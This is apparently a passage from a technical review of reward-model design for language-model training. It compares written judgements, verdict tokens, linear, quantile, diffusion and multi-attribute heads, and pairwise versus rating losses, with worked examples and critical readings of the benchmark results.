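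In one test case, the user asks for the names of two ocean animals. One answer is "Dolphin and shark", and the other lists sharks, whales and dolphins. Before training, the model favoured the second answer because it was more detailed. After training, it wrote in its judgement that the user had asked for two species, and it chose the first answer.

When trained on UltraFeedback, all three forms were 73% to 74% accurate on new pairs from the same source. On RewardBench, the written-judgement model scored 81.9%, the verdict-token model scored 78.9%, and the linear head scored lower than both. The written judgements helped most on safety prompts.

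Mahan and colleagues repeated the experiment with UltraInteract, a dataset of maths, code and logic problems. This time the written-judgement model was less accurate than the linear head on familiar pairs, at 90.2% against about 94%. But on RewardBench's reasoning pairs, the written-judgement model scored 87.2%, the verdict-token model scored 70.8%, and the linear head scored below the 50% expected from guessing.

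These reasoning pairs cover maths and code, so the linear head failed on the same broad subjects it was trained on. But Razin and colleagues' linear heads did very well on RewardBench maths after training on another maths collection, so the failure after UltraInteract comes from that dataset as well as the output form. UltraInteract's examples are reasoning steps in multi-turn exchanges, which may be quite different from RewardBench's complete solutions.

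Before any reward training, the original language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, got 76.6% of the RewardBench reasoning pairs right with written reasoning and 32 votes. This was more than either of the trained models that wrote nothing. On the rest of RewardBench, it scored 78.0%, and training on UltraInteract lowered this to 75.0%. Part of the written-judgement model's advantage on unfamiliar data therefore comes from an ability that the original model already had and training preserved.

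### How much of the gain is extra computation

Generating 32 assessments of 300 tokens each takes about 9,600 passes through the network, while a linear head needs one. Neither group reports a comparison in which the linear head gets the same amount of computation, so their results can't fully separate the effect of the output form from the effect of the extra computation.

Voting over repeated samples can explain the written-judgement model's whole lead in one experiment, but only part of it in another. Mahan and colleagues report that, after UltraFeedback training, 32 votes add 3.8 points on RewardBench. Without them, the written-judgement model would score about 78.1%, slightly below the verdict-token model's 78.9%. After UltraInteract training, voting adds 4.9 points on the reasoning pairs, which leaves about 11 of the 16 points between the two models. Zhang and colleagues likewise found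 that a single assessment could beat the discriminative verifier on college mathematics.

A single assessment still takes hundreds of forward passes, so some of the remaining lead may also come from computation. But extra computation alone is not enough to make a good verifier. Gemini 1.0 Pro, prompted to write 32 assessments but not trained as a verifier, did worse than the much weaker Gemma models that Zhang and colleagues had trained.

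The source of the training judgements matters too. Mahan and colleagues also told the model which response was chosen, had it write a justification, and trained it on these justifications. The resulting model wrote judgements in the same format with similar compute. It matched the DPO-trained model on familiar pairs but did worse than the untrained model on RewardBench. Mahan and colleagues suspect that the justifications were too unlike what the model writes when it does not know the answer. Training on GPT-4's judgements had a similar effect at first, with a RewardBench score of 69.6%, but further rounds of training on the model's own judgements raised this to 78.3%.

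### Ties and expected scores

Pointwise judges that write a whole number have a separate problem, because two responses often get the same number. In this invented example, a model scores two responses from 1 to 5 and assigns these probabilities to the score token:

| Score | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Most likely score | 4 | 4 |
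| Expected score | 3.9 | 4.2 |

The model would write "4" for both responses. The expected score is the sum of each possible score multiplied by its probability. For response A, this is 3 · 0.25 + 4 · 0.60 + 5 · 0.15 = 3.9, and for response B it is 4.2, so B ranks higher. The calculation requires access to the model's token probabilities but no additional run of the model.

*TrustJudge* (2025) argues that taking the most likely score maps different distributions to the same number, while the expected score keeps more of the difference between them. That difference could be noise, in which case using it to break a tie would be no better than flipping a coin.

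Wang and colleagues compared the expected score with the most likely score in four language models that they prompted as judges, without training them as reward models. Across formats and test sets, the expected score was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases. When Llama-3.1-8B scored responses from 1 to 9 without writing an assessment, the most likely scores tied on 35% of RewardBench pairs. In those pairs, the better response had the higher expected score 69% of the time.

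Breaking ties accounts for nearly all of the improvement. Wang and colleagues give half credit for a tie, so breaking the ties should add 0.35 · (0.69 − 0.50), or 6.7 points. Accuracy actually rose by 7.1 points, from 72.2% with the most likely score to 79.3% with the expected score. For GPT-4o, which tied on 17% of pairs, the same calculation accounts for 3.7 of the 4.0 points gained.

Llama's 72.2% would drop to 54.7% under the stricter rule that Zhou and Li use in RMGAP. Their pointwise judges write a whole number from 1 to 10, so ties could well explain why Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did worse than chance as a pointwise judge.

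A finer scale did not reliably prevent ties when the model's most likely score was used. When Wang and colleagues extended the scale to 99 points, Llama still gave both responses the same score in 24% of pairs, and GPT-4o's ties rose from 17% to 20%. Perhaps the models kept giving the same few scores.

Writing an assessment first can undo part of the benefit of expected scores. By the time the model gives a score, its text usually already expresses a definite opinion, so the probabilities concentrate on one number. Writing an assessment reduced the standard deviation of GPT-4o's pointwise scores on RewardBench from 0.103 to 0.039 on a scale from 0 to 1. Llama's accuracy with expected scores was 79.3% without an assessment and 72.7% with one. Across all tests in which judges gave scores, leaving out the assessment improved the expected score in 30 of 40 cases.

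This looks like the opposite of what the 2024 comparisons found, but the set-ups differ. Wang and colleagues used untrained judges, one prompt per format and a single assessment per judgement. Zhang's and Mahan's teams both trained their models to write useful assessments and sampled 32 times. If half of a model's possible assessments would find an error and lead to a score of 2, and the other half would miss it and lead to a 4, a single assessment produces a confident 2 or 4. Averaging many assessments gives 3, which restores the uncertainty.

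The format also matters, because smaller models did need the written assessment when they had to name the better of two responses. Without it, Prometheus-2-7B's accuracy on MT-Bench, a set of chat comparisons with human labels, fell from 75.4% to 33.4%.

### Order effects and consistency

The order of the candidates can affect a pairwise judgement, but not the output of a linear head, which scores each response separately. The usual correction is to run both orders and combine the verdicts. Suppose response A has a 0.9 probability of winning when it comes first and 0.4 when it comes second. Taking a verdict from each run gives each response one win, so they tie. Averaging the probabilities before taking a verdict gives A 0.65, so A wins. With Llama-3.1-8B and a scale that allowed ties, Wang and colleagues raised RewardBench accuracy from 56.7% to 73.1% by averaging first. Even when a judge's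 verdict changes with the order, its preference is often stronger in one direction, usually the correct one.

Listwise judging puts more responses in the prompt, so they can appear in more possible orders. GPT-4o was more accurate when it ranked a whole list directly than when it first compared every pair in writing, but the direct ranking also depended most on the order in which the responses appeared.

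RMGAP tests a related kind of stability with reworded prompts. A reward model counts as consistent on a prompt only if it ranks the four responses in the same order under all three wordings. There are 24 possible rankings, so a model that ranked at random would pass about 0.2% of the time.

| Model | Format | Pairwise accuracy | Best of four | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Linear head | 69.97 | 49.16 | 57.95 |
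| Qwen3-235B | Listwise | 69.77 | 49.27 | 16.34 |
| Qwen3-235B | Pointwise | 58.08 | 34.61 | 40.01 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Listwise | 67.83 | 46.75 | 10.08 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Pointwise | 52.51 | 29.15 | 42.26 |

The best linear head and the 235-billion-parameter listwise judge are almost level in accuracy but more than 41 points apart in consistency. The strict definition of consistency magnifies this gap. If a model had an independent 55% chance of giving its usual ranking each time, it would do so three times in a row about 16% of the time. To reach 58%, it would need an 83% chance each time.

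Zhou and Li attribute the instability to the difficulty of choosing among 24 rankings at once. Their procedure also shuffles the four responses before showing them to the listwise judge, so some rankings may have changed because of the new order rather than the new wording. Testing the same wording with several shuffles would separate the two effects.

These judges also wrote no assessments, because they were prompted to output only a ranking or a score. None of them had been through reward training like Skywork's. The comparison is therefore evidence about prompted listwise ranking, and it doesn't show how consistent a model trained to write a judgement before scoring would be.

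High consistency alone does not make a reward model good either. In RMGAP, each of the four responses is the right answer to a different prompt. A model that ignored the prompt and always ranked the responses by length would be perfectly consistent, but its pairwise accuracy would be 50% and it would pick the best of four only 25% of the time. The two log-ratio models in the benchmark come fairly close to this pattern, with consistency of 56% to 59%, about the same as Skywork's, but pairwise accuracy of only about 55%.

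### Moving the reasoning into a one-token score

If written reasoning improves the score, a second model might learn to predict that score without writing the reasoning. Jin, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Z-Reward*, tried this with reward models for generated images. Their teacher, a 27-billion-parameter model that takes images and text, writes out its reasoning and then gives a probability for each possible score. The student, with 9 billion parameters, sees the same image and prompt but has to produce the score distribution immediately. Training minimises

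KL( q_teacher(s | input, reasoning) ‖ q_student(s | input) )

where s is the score. The student never sees the reasoning. For a given input, this loss is lowest on average when the student's distribution equals the teacher's distribution averaged over all the reasoning the teacher might write. In principle, then, the student learns in one pass what voting over many assessments estimates.

Jin and colleagues measured how often each model ranked two images for the same prompt as human annotators did. The teacher reached 89.6%. The results for the 9-billion-parameter models were:

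| Training of the 9B model | Accuracy | Tokens written per score |
|---|---|---|
| Human scores, no reasoning | 74.6 | 1 |
| Imitating the teacher's reasoning | 83.1 | about 750 |
| Learning to reason from human scores | 84.0 | about 750 |
| Predicting the teacher's score distribution | 88.6 | 1 |

The student came within a point of the teacher and beat both 9-billion-parameter models that wrote out their reasoning. High accuracy on this task therefore did not require long reasoning at scoring time, although the method still uses it once, when the teacher labels the training data.

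The experiment doesn't show that reasoning made the teacher's distributions so useful. A larger model's score probabilities can be informative without any reasoning, and Jin and colleagues don't report a student that learned from a 27B teacher that scores without reasoning. Their student beat the 27B models trained to score without reasoning first, which reached 81.4% and 84.3%, but those models also had different training objectives. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the teacher's score may sometimes depend more on direct training with human scores than on the reasoning it has just written.

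Computing the teacher's training reward from its expected score instead of its written score also improved accuracy under both reinforcement learning methods tested. A teacher whose expected scores for two images are 3.8 and 4.2 may write "4" for both, and a reward based on the written score would then be the same for both.

All of these results are for image generation and were measured on an internal test set, whose images came from the same annotation project as the training data. Mahan and colleagues found that written judgements helped most clearly on unfamiliar pairs, and a student that has learned only the teacher's scores might lose that benefit when the prompts change. Comparing the teacher and the student on unfamiliar text responses would test this.

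## One score, several scores or a distribution of scores

The student model of Jin and colleagues assigned a probability to each possible score token. A head attached to the hidden representation can also produce a distribution, and its scores need not be whole numbers. The heads compared below all take as input the vector h(x, y) at the end of the response. They differ in their output (one number, several attribute scores, quantiles or random samples) and in the loss used to train them.

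### A response that divides opinion

Suppose every annotator rates response A at 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. Half of them rate response B at 1.0, and the other half rate it at 0.1.

A regression head learns from ratings. If s is the rating, its loss is the squared error

( r(x, y) − s )²

The squared error, averaged over annotators, is smallest when the reward equals the mean rating, which is 0.6 for A and 0.55 for B. For B, this leaves a loss of 0.2025, the variance of its ratings. The head cannot remove this loss, and its output does not show how much the ratings vary.

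A head trained on pairs learns only from annotators' choices, so its score reflects how many people prefer each response but not how strongly they prefer it. If each annotator picks the response they rated higher, half choose A and half choose B, and the Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when the two rewards are equal. If everyone had rated A at 0.2 instead, the mean would favour B by 0.35, but the choices would still split evenly.

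A quantile head estimates the value q below which a given share τ of the ratings fall. Its loss is

τ · (s − q) if s ≥ q, and (1 − τ) · (q − s) if s < q

With τ = 0.25, the loss for guessing too high is three times the loss for guessing too low by the same amount. For response B, the average loss is 0.1125 at q = 0.1, 0.225 at q = 0.55 and 0.3375 at q = 1.0, so the head learns 0.1. With τ = 0.75, it learns 1.0.

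| Output | Response A | Response B | What it retains about B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean rating | 0.6 | 0.55 | The average only |
| Pairwise score | 0 | 0 | An even split of votes against A |
| Mean and standard deviation | 0.6 and 0 | 0.55 and 0.45 | That people disagree, but not that they form two groups |
| Quantiles at 25% and 75% | 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.1 and 1.0 | The position of each group |
| Many samples | all 0.6 | half 0.1, half 1.0 | Nearly everything |

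A Gaussian head, which outputs a mean and a variance, would give B a bell curve that peaks at 0.55, a rating nobody chose.

A pairwise score also implies a distribution of fixed shape. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, derive the Bradley-Terry formula by assuming that an annotator perceives each response's true reward plus a random personal error. If all the errors come independently from the same Gumbel distribution (a skewed bell curve), the probability of preferring one response over another is the sigmoid of the difference in their true rewards. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) proves that Bradley-Terry is a special case of a model that gives every response its own distribution. Responses A and B violate the assumption that the errors have equal spread.

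### Ratings against pairs

Regression needs ratings and Bradley-Terry needs pairs, so a fair comparison requires both kinds of label for the same responses. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) collected both and trained Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on each kind of label. Annotators rated two responses to each prompt on five attributes, such as helpfulness and correctness, and then judged whether one was slightly better, better or much better than the other.

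They tried three pairwise losses. Let Δ be the chosen response's reward minus the rejected one's, and let m be 1, 2 or 3 according to the strength of the preference:

regular: −ln σ(Δ)

margin: −ln σ(Δ − m)

scaled: −m · ln σ(Δ)

If Δ is 1.3 and the preference is strong (m = 3), these give 0.241, 1.868 and 0.723. The margin loss pushes the two rewards at least m apart, while the scaled loss counts a strong preference as three ordinary ones. Accuracy on RewardBench, in per cent, was:

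| Training | Overall | Chat Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings, helpfulness only | 93.0 | 84.2 |
| Ratings, five attributes | 92.4 | 85.5 |
| Pairs, regular loss | 91.5 | 80.3 |
| Pairs, margin loss | 91.5 | 78.5 |
| Pairs, scaled loss | 92.7 | 83.5 |
| Helpfulness ratings, then pairs with the scaled loss | 93.7 | 85.7 |

Regression beats the regular pairwise loss by 1.5 points, but it beats a pairwise loss that accounts for preference strength by only 0.3 points. With 2,985 test pairs, that gap is too small to show which is better. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues conclude that the choice of method matters less than using all the information in the labels.

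Responses A and B show why preference strength helps. The annotators who prefer B do so by 0.4, and those who prefer A by 0.5. If each vote counts in proportion to its strength, the scaled loss is lowest when σ(r(B) − r(A)) = 0.4/0.9, which puts B's reward 0.22 below A's. This ranks A above B, as the mean ratings do, whereas unweighted votes gave a tie.

The experiment did not test divided opinion in this way. The researchers averaged the annotators' preferences for each pair and excluded pairs with wide disagreement or an average near zero, which removed nearly a third of the pairs. They would have excluded the pair of A and B.

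Ratings and pairs also contain somewhat different information. In 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness ratings, annotators consistently preferred one response, which may explain why training on both worked best. Ratings also give the scores a fixed meaning. The regression model's outputs mostly stay between 0 and 4, so a developer can discard every training example that scores below 3. The best pairwise model's rewards have no fixed scale and ranged from −33.5 to 2.7 on RewardBench.

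On the same data, models that learned to write the annotators' justifications before naming the better response reached at most 88.4%, while a model that only named the better response reached 90.0%.

### When the right order is enough

Best-of-N selection works with inaccurate rewards as long as they rank the responses correctly. If three responses have true rewards of 1, 2 and 4, scores of 1, 2 and 2.5 lead to the same choice. Sun and colleagues call this property order consistency, meaning that the learned reward can be any strictly increasing function of the true one.

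The order of the responses may not be enough for other uses. Under the true rewards, a policy that produces the first and third responses equally often averages 2.5 and does better than one that always produces the second. Under the learned rewards, it averages 1.75 and does worse, even though the reward model ranks all three responses correctly.

A model can still learn the correct order from noisy labels. Sun and colleagues assume that annotators are right at least half the time, and more often when the true difference is larger. The majority label for any pair then matches the true order, so the model that best predicts the labels also ranks correctly. Their formal guarantee is much weaker than this argument. For example, if a model agrees with 99.75% of the labels, the bound guarantees the correct order for only 75% of pairs, minus the share of pairs on which annotators are right less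 than about 97% of the time. Most preference data is too noisy for any model to agree with the labels that often.

Because only the order matters for choosing a response, they replace the pairwise loss with ordinary classification of single responses:

−ln σ( r(x, y⁺) ) − ln σ( −r(x, y⁻) )

This loss has the same form as the verdict-token loss but uses the head's score instead of the log-odds of "Yes". The score estimates the log-odds that a response wins a comparison with a randomly chosen opponent. Since each response enters the loss separately, developers can also use standard classifiers such as decision trees.

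To compare the losses, Sun and colleagues computed the hidden representations in advance and trained only small models on top of them. They used six language models, two datasets of helpfulness and harmlessness prompts, and five random seeds. Existing reward models simulated the annotators, so the researchers could vary the error rate between 5% and 38%. Each trained model then picked the best of 500 responses, and the researchers used the simulated annotator's reward to measure the quality of that choice.

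Bradley-Terry did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong, but classification held up better as the labels got noisier. The loss alone can therefore change which model does best, and it may explain part of the gap between Razin and colleagues' verdict-token and linear-head models. A simulated annotator makes more mistakes on close pairs but doesn't reproduce people's divided opinions or shifting standards, so the 10% threshold may not carry over to human labels.

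The same experiments included pairs of responses to different prompts. Unlike pairs that share a prompt, these help determine how rewards compare across prompts. Training on them improved the chosen responses, mainly when the two responses to a single prompt were similar in quality. Cross-prompt comparisons are easy for a simulated annotator, which already gives every response a number, but people may find them harder.

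### Several scores from one representation

A developer can make a reward model output M attribute scores by replacing the linear head's single vector with M vectors w₁, …, w_M and minimising the sum of squared errors over the attributes that annotators have rated. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) introduced ArmoRM, which does this for 19 attributes. Its backbone comes from a Llama 3 8B reward model trained on preference pairs and stays frozen while the attribute vectors are trained on ratings.

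A second network, the gating network, reads only the prompt and assigns a weight gₘ(x) to each attribute. It learns from preference pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss. The final reward is the weighted sum

r(x, y) = Σₘ gₘ(x) · ⟨wₘ, h(x, y)⟩ = ⟨ Σₘ gₘ(x) · wₘ, h(x, y) ⟩

The right-hand side is an ordinary linear-head reward, except that its vector depends on the prompt. For any one prompt, ArmoRM can only rank responses in ways that some linear head could. Any difference in how it generalises must therefore come from how it computes that vector from ratings and the prompt.

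*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for inspecting reward models, compares ArmoRM with Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, which has a single score. It measures how far into the network the difference between a chosen and a rejected response reaches half its final size. This point is about 90% of the way through Skywork, while in ArmoRM it is earlier on average and varies much more between pairs. The paper attributes this to ArmoRM's several objectives. But ArmoRM's backbone was trained with a single score and then frozen, so the objectives could have affected only how the head uses the backbone's output. The two models also differ in training data.

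Wen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Pragma-VL*, trained the backbone as well, in a reward model for answers to questions about images. GPT-4o rated the helpfulness and harmlessness of each answer and chose weights for the two according to the question. The researchers compared three designs, all built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B:

- The single-head model emits only the weighted score.
- The sequential model first learns the two attribute scores, then freezes those heads and trains a small network to turn their outputs into one score.
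- The parallel model learns helpfulness, harmlessness and the weighted score at the same time.

The parallel model's loss combines pairs and ratings:

−(1 − λ) · ln σ( r_w(x, y⁺) − r_w(x, y⁻) ) + λ · ‖ r(x, y) − s ‖²

Here r_w is the weighted score, r is the vector of all three scores, s contains their labels, and λ sets the relative weight of the two parts. On pairs whose labelled scores differed by at least 2, the weighted score was right 79.1% of the time for the single head, 85.5% for the sequential model and 96.3% for the parallel model.

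Wen and colleagues attribute the sequential model's lower accuracy to errors passed from its first stage to its second. Missing information is another likely cause. An answer that scores 2 for helpfulness and −1 for harmlessness has a weighted score of 2 if only helpfulness matters for the question, and 0.5 if both matter equally. A network given only the two attribute scores can't distinguish these cases.

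The single-head and parallel models both compute the weighted score directly from the hidden representation, so the 17-point gap between them must come from training. Only the parallel model was trained on attribute labels, which may have led its backbone to represent the two qualities more clearly. Wen and colleagues also use Fisher information, which measures how precisely data can determine a model's weights, to prove that the parallel design has lower error. This proof also depends on the extra information in the attribute labels.

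This comparison measures how well the three designs rank answers in the researchers' own validation set, before any reinforcement learning. It does not show how they handle unfamiliar answers or how they compare as training rewards. The main policy in *Pragma-VL* learned from the parallel model's weighted score. To make the parallel model more robust, the researchers added examples whose rejected responses were formulaic answers that had exploited a single-head reward, which hints at a problem with the single head.

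### Quantiles on a frozen backbone

*Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (Dorka, 2024) replaced each attribute score with a set of quantiles. Its model, QRM, keeps the Llama 3 8B backbone frozen and trains one linear layer per attribute and quantile. As in ArmoRM, a gating network mixes the attributes and learns from preference pairs. The reward is the average of the mixed quantiles.

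On RewardBench, QRM scored 91.2% and ArmoRM 90.8%. QRM was better on three of the four categories and 1.1 points worse on safety. The overall lead of 0.4 points is weak evidence for the quantile loss, especially because QRM uses the same kind of formula as ArmoRM when it ranks responses by average reward, since an average of linear functions is also linear. That ranking does not use the additional information about the distribution's shape.

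That information could still help distinguish response A from response B. But many datasets give only one rating per response, so a head has to learn the spread from different responses with similar hidden representations. Their ratings may differ because people disagree, or because the responses differ in ways that the frozen backbone does not capture. The quantile loss cannot separate these two causes.

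### A diffusion head

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reward Models*, object that quantile and Gaussian heads fix the form of the distribution in advance. Their head instead learns to generate rewards from noise, as image generators do with pictures. In training, it receives a noisy version of a rating r,

r_t = √a · r + √(1 − a) · ε

where ε is random noise from a standard Gaussian and a, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the rating survives at step t. The head sees r_t, the step and the hidden representation h, and predicts the noise. Its loss is the squared error

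‖ ε̂(r_t, t, h) − ε ‖²

taken over the attributes that have ratings.

A head trained with a squared error on the ratings themselves would learn only their mean. Here the head also receives the noisy value as input, so it averages only over ratings that could have produced that value. With a = 0.99, for example, response B's two ratings become 0.995 and 0.0995, plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. A noisy value of 0.8 is two standard deviations from the first and seven from the second. It almost certainly came from a rating of 1.0, so the head learns to move it towards 1.0.

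To score a response, the head starts from pure noise and removes it in ten steps. It does this from 32 random starting points and averages the results over samples and attributes to get the reward. The head has about 12 million weights and sits on the frozen 7.5-billion-parameter backbone of FsfairX, a Llama 3 reward model trained on pairs. Scoring takes 1.63 times as long as with FsfairX's own head.

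The researchers trained one version on ArmoRM's training corpus, which has 569,000 examples with ratings on up to 19 attributes, and another on 273,000 preference pairs. The pairs have no ratings, so the researchers gave the chosen and rejected responses artificial targets one point apart, centred on zero, and added a Bradley-Terry loss on the denoised rewards. Wang, He and colleagues report six scores from five benchmarks. The last column below gives the average of their scores, recalculated without RMB, a benchmark of helpfulness and harmlessness.

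| Model | Output | RMB | Average of six | Average without RMB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | One score, from pairs | 70.2 | 64.3 | 63.1 |
| ArmoRM | 19 attributes | 64.6 | 62.3 | 61.9 |
| QRM (Llama 3.1) | Quantiles | 61.1 | 64.1 | 64.7 |
| URM (Llama 3.1) | Mean and variance | 65.7 | 66.1 | 66.1 |
| Diffusion, ratings | 19 attributes, samples | 78.0 | 66.2 | 63.9 |
| Diffusion, pairs | One score, samples | 78.2 | 65.8 | 63.3 |

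### Where the diffusion head's lead comes from

Wang, He and colleagues present the diffusion head, ArmoRM and QRM as having the same data and backbone. This is plausible for the diffusion head and ArmoRM, because both use a frozen Llama 3 backbone trained on pairs and the diffusion head was trained on ArmoRM's corpus. The QRM in the table is a later release with Llama 3.1 in its name, so its backbone is probably different.

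The diffusion head's lead over QRM comes entirely from RMB. Without that benchmark, QRM is ahead by 0.8 points. The RMB figures for the diffusion models and the baselines may not measure the same thing. The paper takes many baseline results from an earlier publication, and it lists separate RMB results for choosing the best of several responses. The main table's RMB number is 4 to 9 points higher than the best-of-several result for the seven baselines with both figures, and 14 points higher for the two diffusion models. This pattern would arise if the baseline numbers are averages of pairwise and best-of-several accuracy while the diffusion numbers are pairwise only. Averaging the two for the diffusion model trained on ratings would lower its RMB score to 70.9 and its overall average to 65.0.

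That would still leave it 2.7 points ahead of ArmoRM. On the best-of-several part of RMB, where both models are clearly scored on the same measure, the diffusion head leads by 63.8 to 56.7. So it probably ranks responses better than ArmoRM's head. But a diffusion head is a non-linear function of h, while ArmoRM's head is linear for any given prompt. Training a non-linear regression head of similar size on the same ratings would show whether the benefit comes from modelling a distribution or just from a more flexible head.

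Results under different sampling settings give some reason to doubt that the head helps by modelling the distribution accurately. When scoring, the head predicts the noise with and without the text, then multiplies the difference between the two predictions by a guidance factor. A factor of 1 aims to sample from the learned distribution, and larger values exaggerate the effect of the text. On RewardBench 2, a best-of-four successor to RewardBench, the version trained on ratings scores 57.6% with a factor of 1 and 65.6% with the chosen factor of 7. Denoising in 100 steps instead of 10, which should follow the learned process more closely, lowers the score to 49.4%.

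URM, a Gaussian model that can represent only one peak, averages 66.1 on the benchmark, practically the same as the diffusion head's 66.2. These averages therefore give no evidence that representing several peaks improves ranking. But URM was built on Llama 3.1, so they also don't show that a Gaussian head would do as well as the diffusion head on the same backbone and data.

The researchers repeated the scoring with ten random seeds and got an average of 65.9, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The seeds change the noise used in scoring one trained model, so the standard deviation does not measure variation between training runs, which could be considerable. In the search for settings, heads with three, four and five layers reached 62.9%, 59.8% and 62.0% on RewardBench 2, an irregular pattern that may partly be chance. The researchers also used one of the six reported scores to choose the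 model during this search.

### Does the spread match human disagreement?

Ranking benchmarks use one label per pair, so they are a poor test of whether a head has learned how people's opinions vary. Wang, He and colleagues therefore compared the samples with repeated human ratings from HelpSteer2, which use a scale from 0 to 4. Annotators' helpfulness ratings differed by at least 2 points on 43.5% of responses.

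The Wasserstein distance is the average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. On helpfulness, it was 0.80 for the diffusion head and 1.03 for a baseline that used the overall distribution of ratings for every response. The head has therefore learned something about individual responses, though an error of 0.80 is large on a five-point scale. On correctness, the head was again better on this measure, but the baseline was slightly better on two others.

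The number of peaks is a weak signal of disagreement. The head produced several separate groups of samples for 55.5% of the responses with a rating range of at least 2, and for 37.6% of the others. At the rate of disagreement in this data, only about 53% of the responses with several groups had a rating range of at least 2.

Wang, He and colleagues also used the samples to reject uncertain comparisons. When the model skipped the most uncertain 30% of RMB helpfulness pairs, its accuracy on the rest was 88.1%, up from 80.8% without skipping. A linear head could also skip pairs with nearly equal rewards, so we can't attribute the gain to the distribution without comparing it with that simpler rule.

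If the model has to choose every time, the spread can be used as a penalty. Subtracting 0.4 standard deviations from the mean would leave response A at 0.6 and lower B from 0.55 to 0.37. In the experiments, this rule improved best-of-several accuracy in every setting, but only by 0.06 to 0.38 points.

Sampling adds its own error, because a random reward can rank two responses wrongly even if the learned distribution is perfect. The average of 32 samples from B's true distribution would exceed 0.6 about 30% of the time, putting B above A. The version trained on ratings scored 56.5% on RewardBench 2 with one sample and 65.6% with 32. Wang, He and colleagues describe taking more samples as a way to improve scoring with more computation, but much of the improvement may come from reducing noise that a linear head never adds.

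## Small changes to the head and to its training

The diffusion head is non-linear, and a head that outputs a single score can be non-linear too. The developer only needs to add a layer between the hidden representation and the score:

r(x, y) = ⟨ u, φ( W · h(x, y) + c ) ⟩

W is a learned matrix, c is a learned vector, and φ is an activation function, which acts on each number separately. Common choices for φ are ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero; tanh, which maps every number into the range from −1 to 1; and SiLU, which multiplies a number z by σ(z).

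### Depth and activation

An extra layer lets the head combine features in ways that a linear head cannot. Suppose one feature, a, is 1 if the request is harmful and 0 otherwise, and another, b, is 1 if the response refuses and 0 otherwise. A linear head computes u₁a + u₂b. Two responses to the same prompt have the same a, so refusing changes the score by u₂ whatever the request, and the head is wrong about either harmful or harmless requests. A two-layer head can compute 2 · ReLU(a + b − 1) − ReLU(b), which gives refusing a score of 1 for a harmful request and −1 for a harmless one, while complying always scores 0.

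But the backbone is itself a deep non-linear network. If training can change it, it can learn a feature for "responds appropriately", which a linear head can use directly. An extra layer in the head should therefore help most when the backbone is frozen or training is short.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *BaseReward*, compared seven heads on a trainable backbone, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which takes images as well as text. The training data was a collection of about 200,000 preference pairs. Accuracy in per cent was:

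| Layers | Activation | VL-Reward Bench: reasoning | Hallucination | General | Overall | MM-RLHF-Reward Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 64.5 | 67.4 | 79.1 | 71.2 | 87.1 |
| 2 | None | 66.3 | 68.8 | 77.9 | 71.7 | 90.0 |
| 2 | Tanh | 64.5 | 76.7 | 78.9 | 74.8 | 90.1 |
| 2 | SiLU | 67.9 | 79.7 | 79.1 | 76.5 | 92.9 |
| 3 | SiLU | 67.6 | 67.2 | 77.3 | 71.4 | 90.6 |
| 4 | SiLU | 65.4 | 63.4 | 76.9 | 69.1 | 88.2 |
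| 5 | SiLU | 66.7 | 73.2 | 78.3 | 73.5 | 88.8 |

The paper concludes that a single linear layer gives the worst results and two layers with SiLU the best. The linear layer is worst only on MM-RLHF-Reward Bench, since the four-layer head does worse on VL-Reward Bench.

The heads in the first two rows can compute exactly the same scores, because multiplying by two matrices in turn, with no activation function between them, is the same as multiplying by a single matrix. They still differ by 2.9 points on MM-RLHF-Reward Bench. That difference must come from the course of training or from chance, which makes it a useful check on the other rows. Nearly all the published percentages for this benchmark fit a test set of 170 pairs, so 2.9 points is 5 pairs, and the SiLU head's lead over the linear head is 10 pairs.

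On VL-Reward Bench, most of the SiLU head's advantage comes from the hallucination category, where it leads the linear head by 12.3 points. The two are equal in the general category. Hallucination scores fall with three and four layers and rise again with five, which looks more like variation between runs than an effect of depth. Elsewhere, the paper reports results for a model with apparently the same head, data and backbone. Its scores in the three VL-Reward Bench categories are within 1.3 points of those in the table, but it scores 89.4% on MM-RLHF-Reward Bench instead of 92.9%. A non-linear head may well help with spotting hallucinations, but two layers are not clearly best.

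The advantage doesn't seem to carry over to text. In *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024) trained text reward models with either a linear head or a two-layer head (1,024 hidden units and ReLU). They compared the heads on RewardBench in eight settings, combining two backbones, two training set sizes and two auxiliary losses. The linear head scored higher in four settings, lower in three and the same in one, and the two heads' overall averages differ by less than 0.1 points. With their preferred auxiliary loss, the linear head averaged 74.7% and the two-layer head 73.4%. The linear head's lead was largest on reasoning, at 3.9 to 15.5 points.

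This comparison is not perfectly matched either, because the auxiliary loss had a smaller weight with the linear head. In a further test, adding another layer raised scores slightly on two benchmarks and lowered them on a third. Perhaps judging an answer about an image depends more on combining features, since the same sentence can be true of one picture and false of another. The two groups' results may also differ by chance.

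### Why the loss stretches the rewards

The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on reward differences, so it does not fix the offset of the rewards. It does not fix their scale either, because the loss keeps falling as the differences grow. For a pair with a reward difference of 1.3, doubling both rewards lowers the loss from 0.241 to 0.072 without changing the ranking.

A linear-head reward equals ‖u‖ · ‖h‖ · cos θ, where θ is the angle between the head's vector and the hidden representation. Training can therefore increase the difference by lengthening u or the representations. If a training step could move the representations freely, it would add η · g · u to the chosen one and subtract the same amount from the rejected one. Ignoring terms of order η², their squared lengths would change by

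2η · g · r(x, y⁺) for the chosen response and −2η · g · r(x, y⁻) for the rejected one

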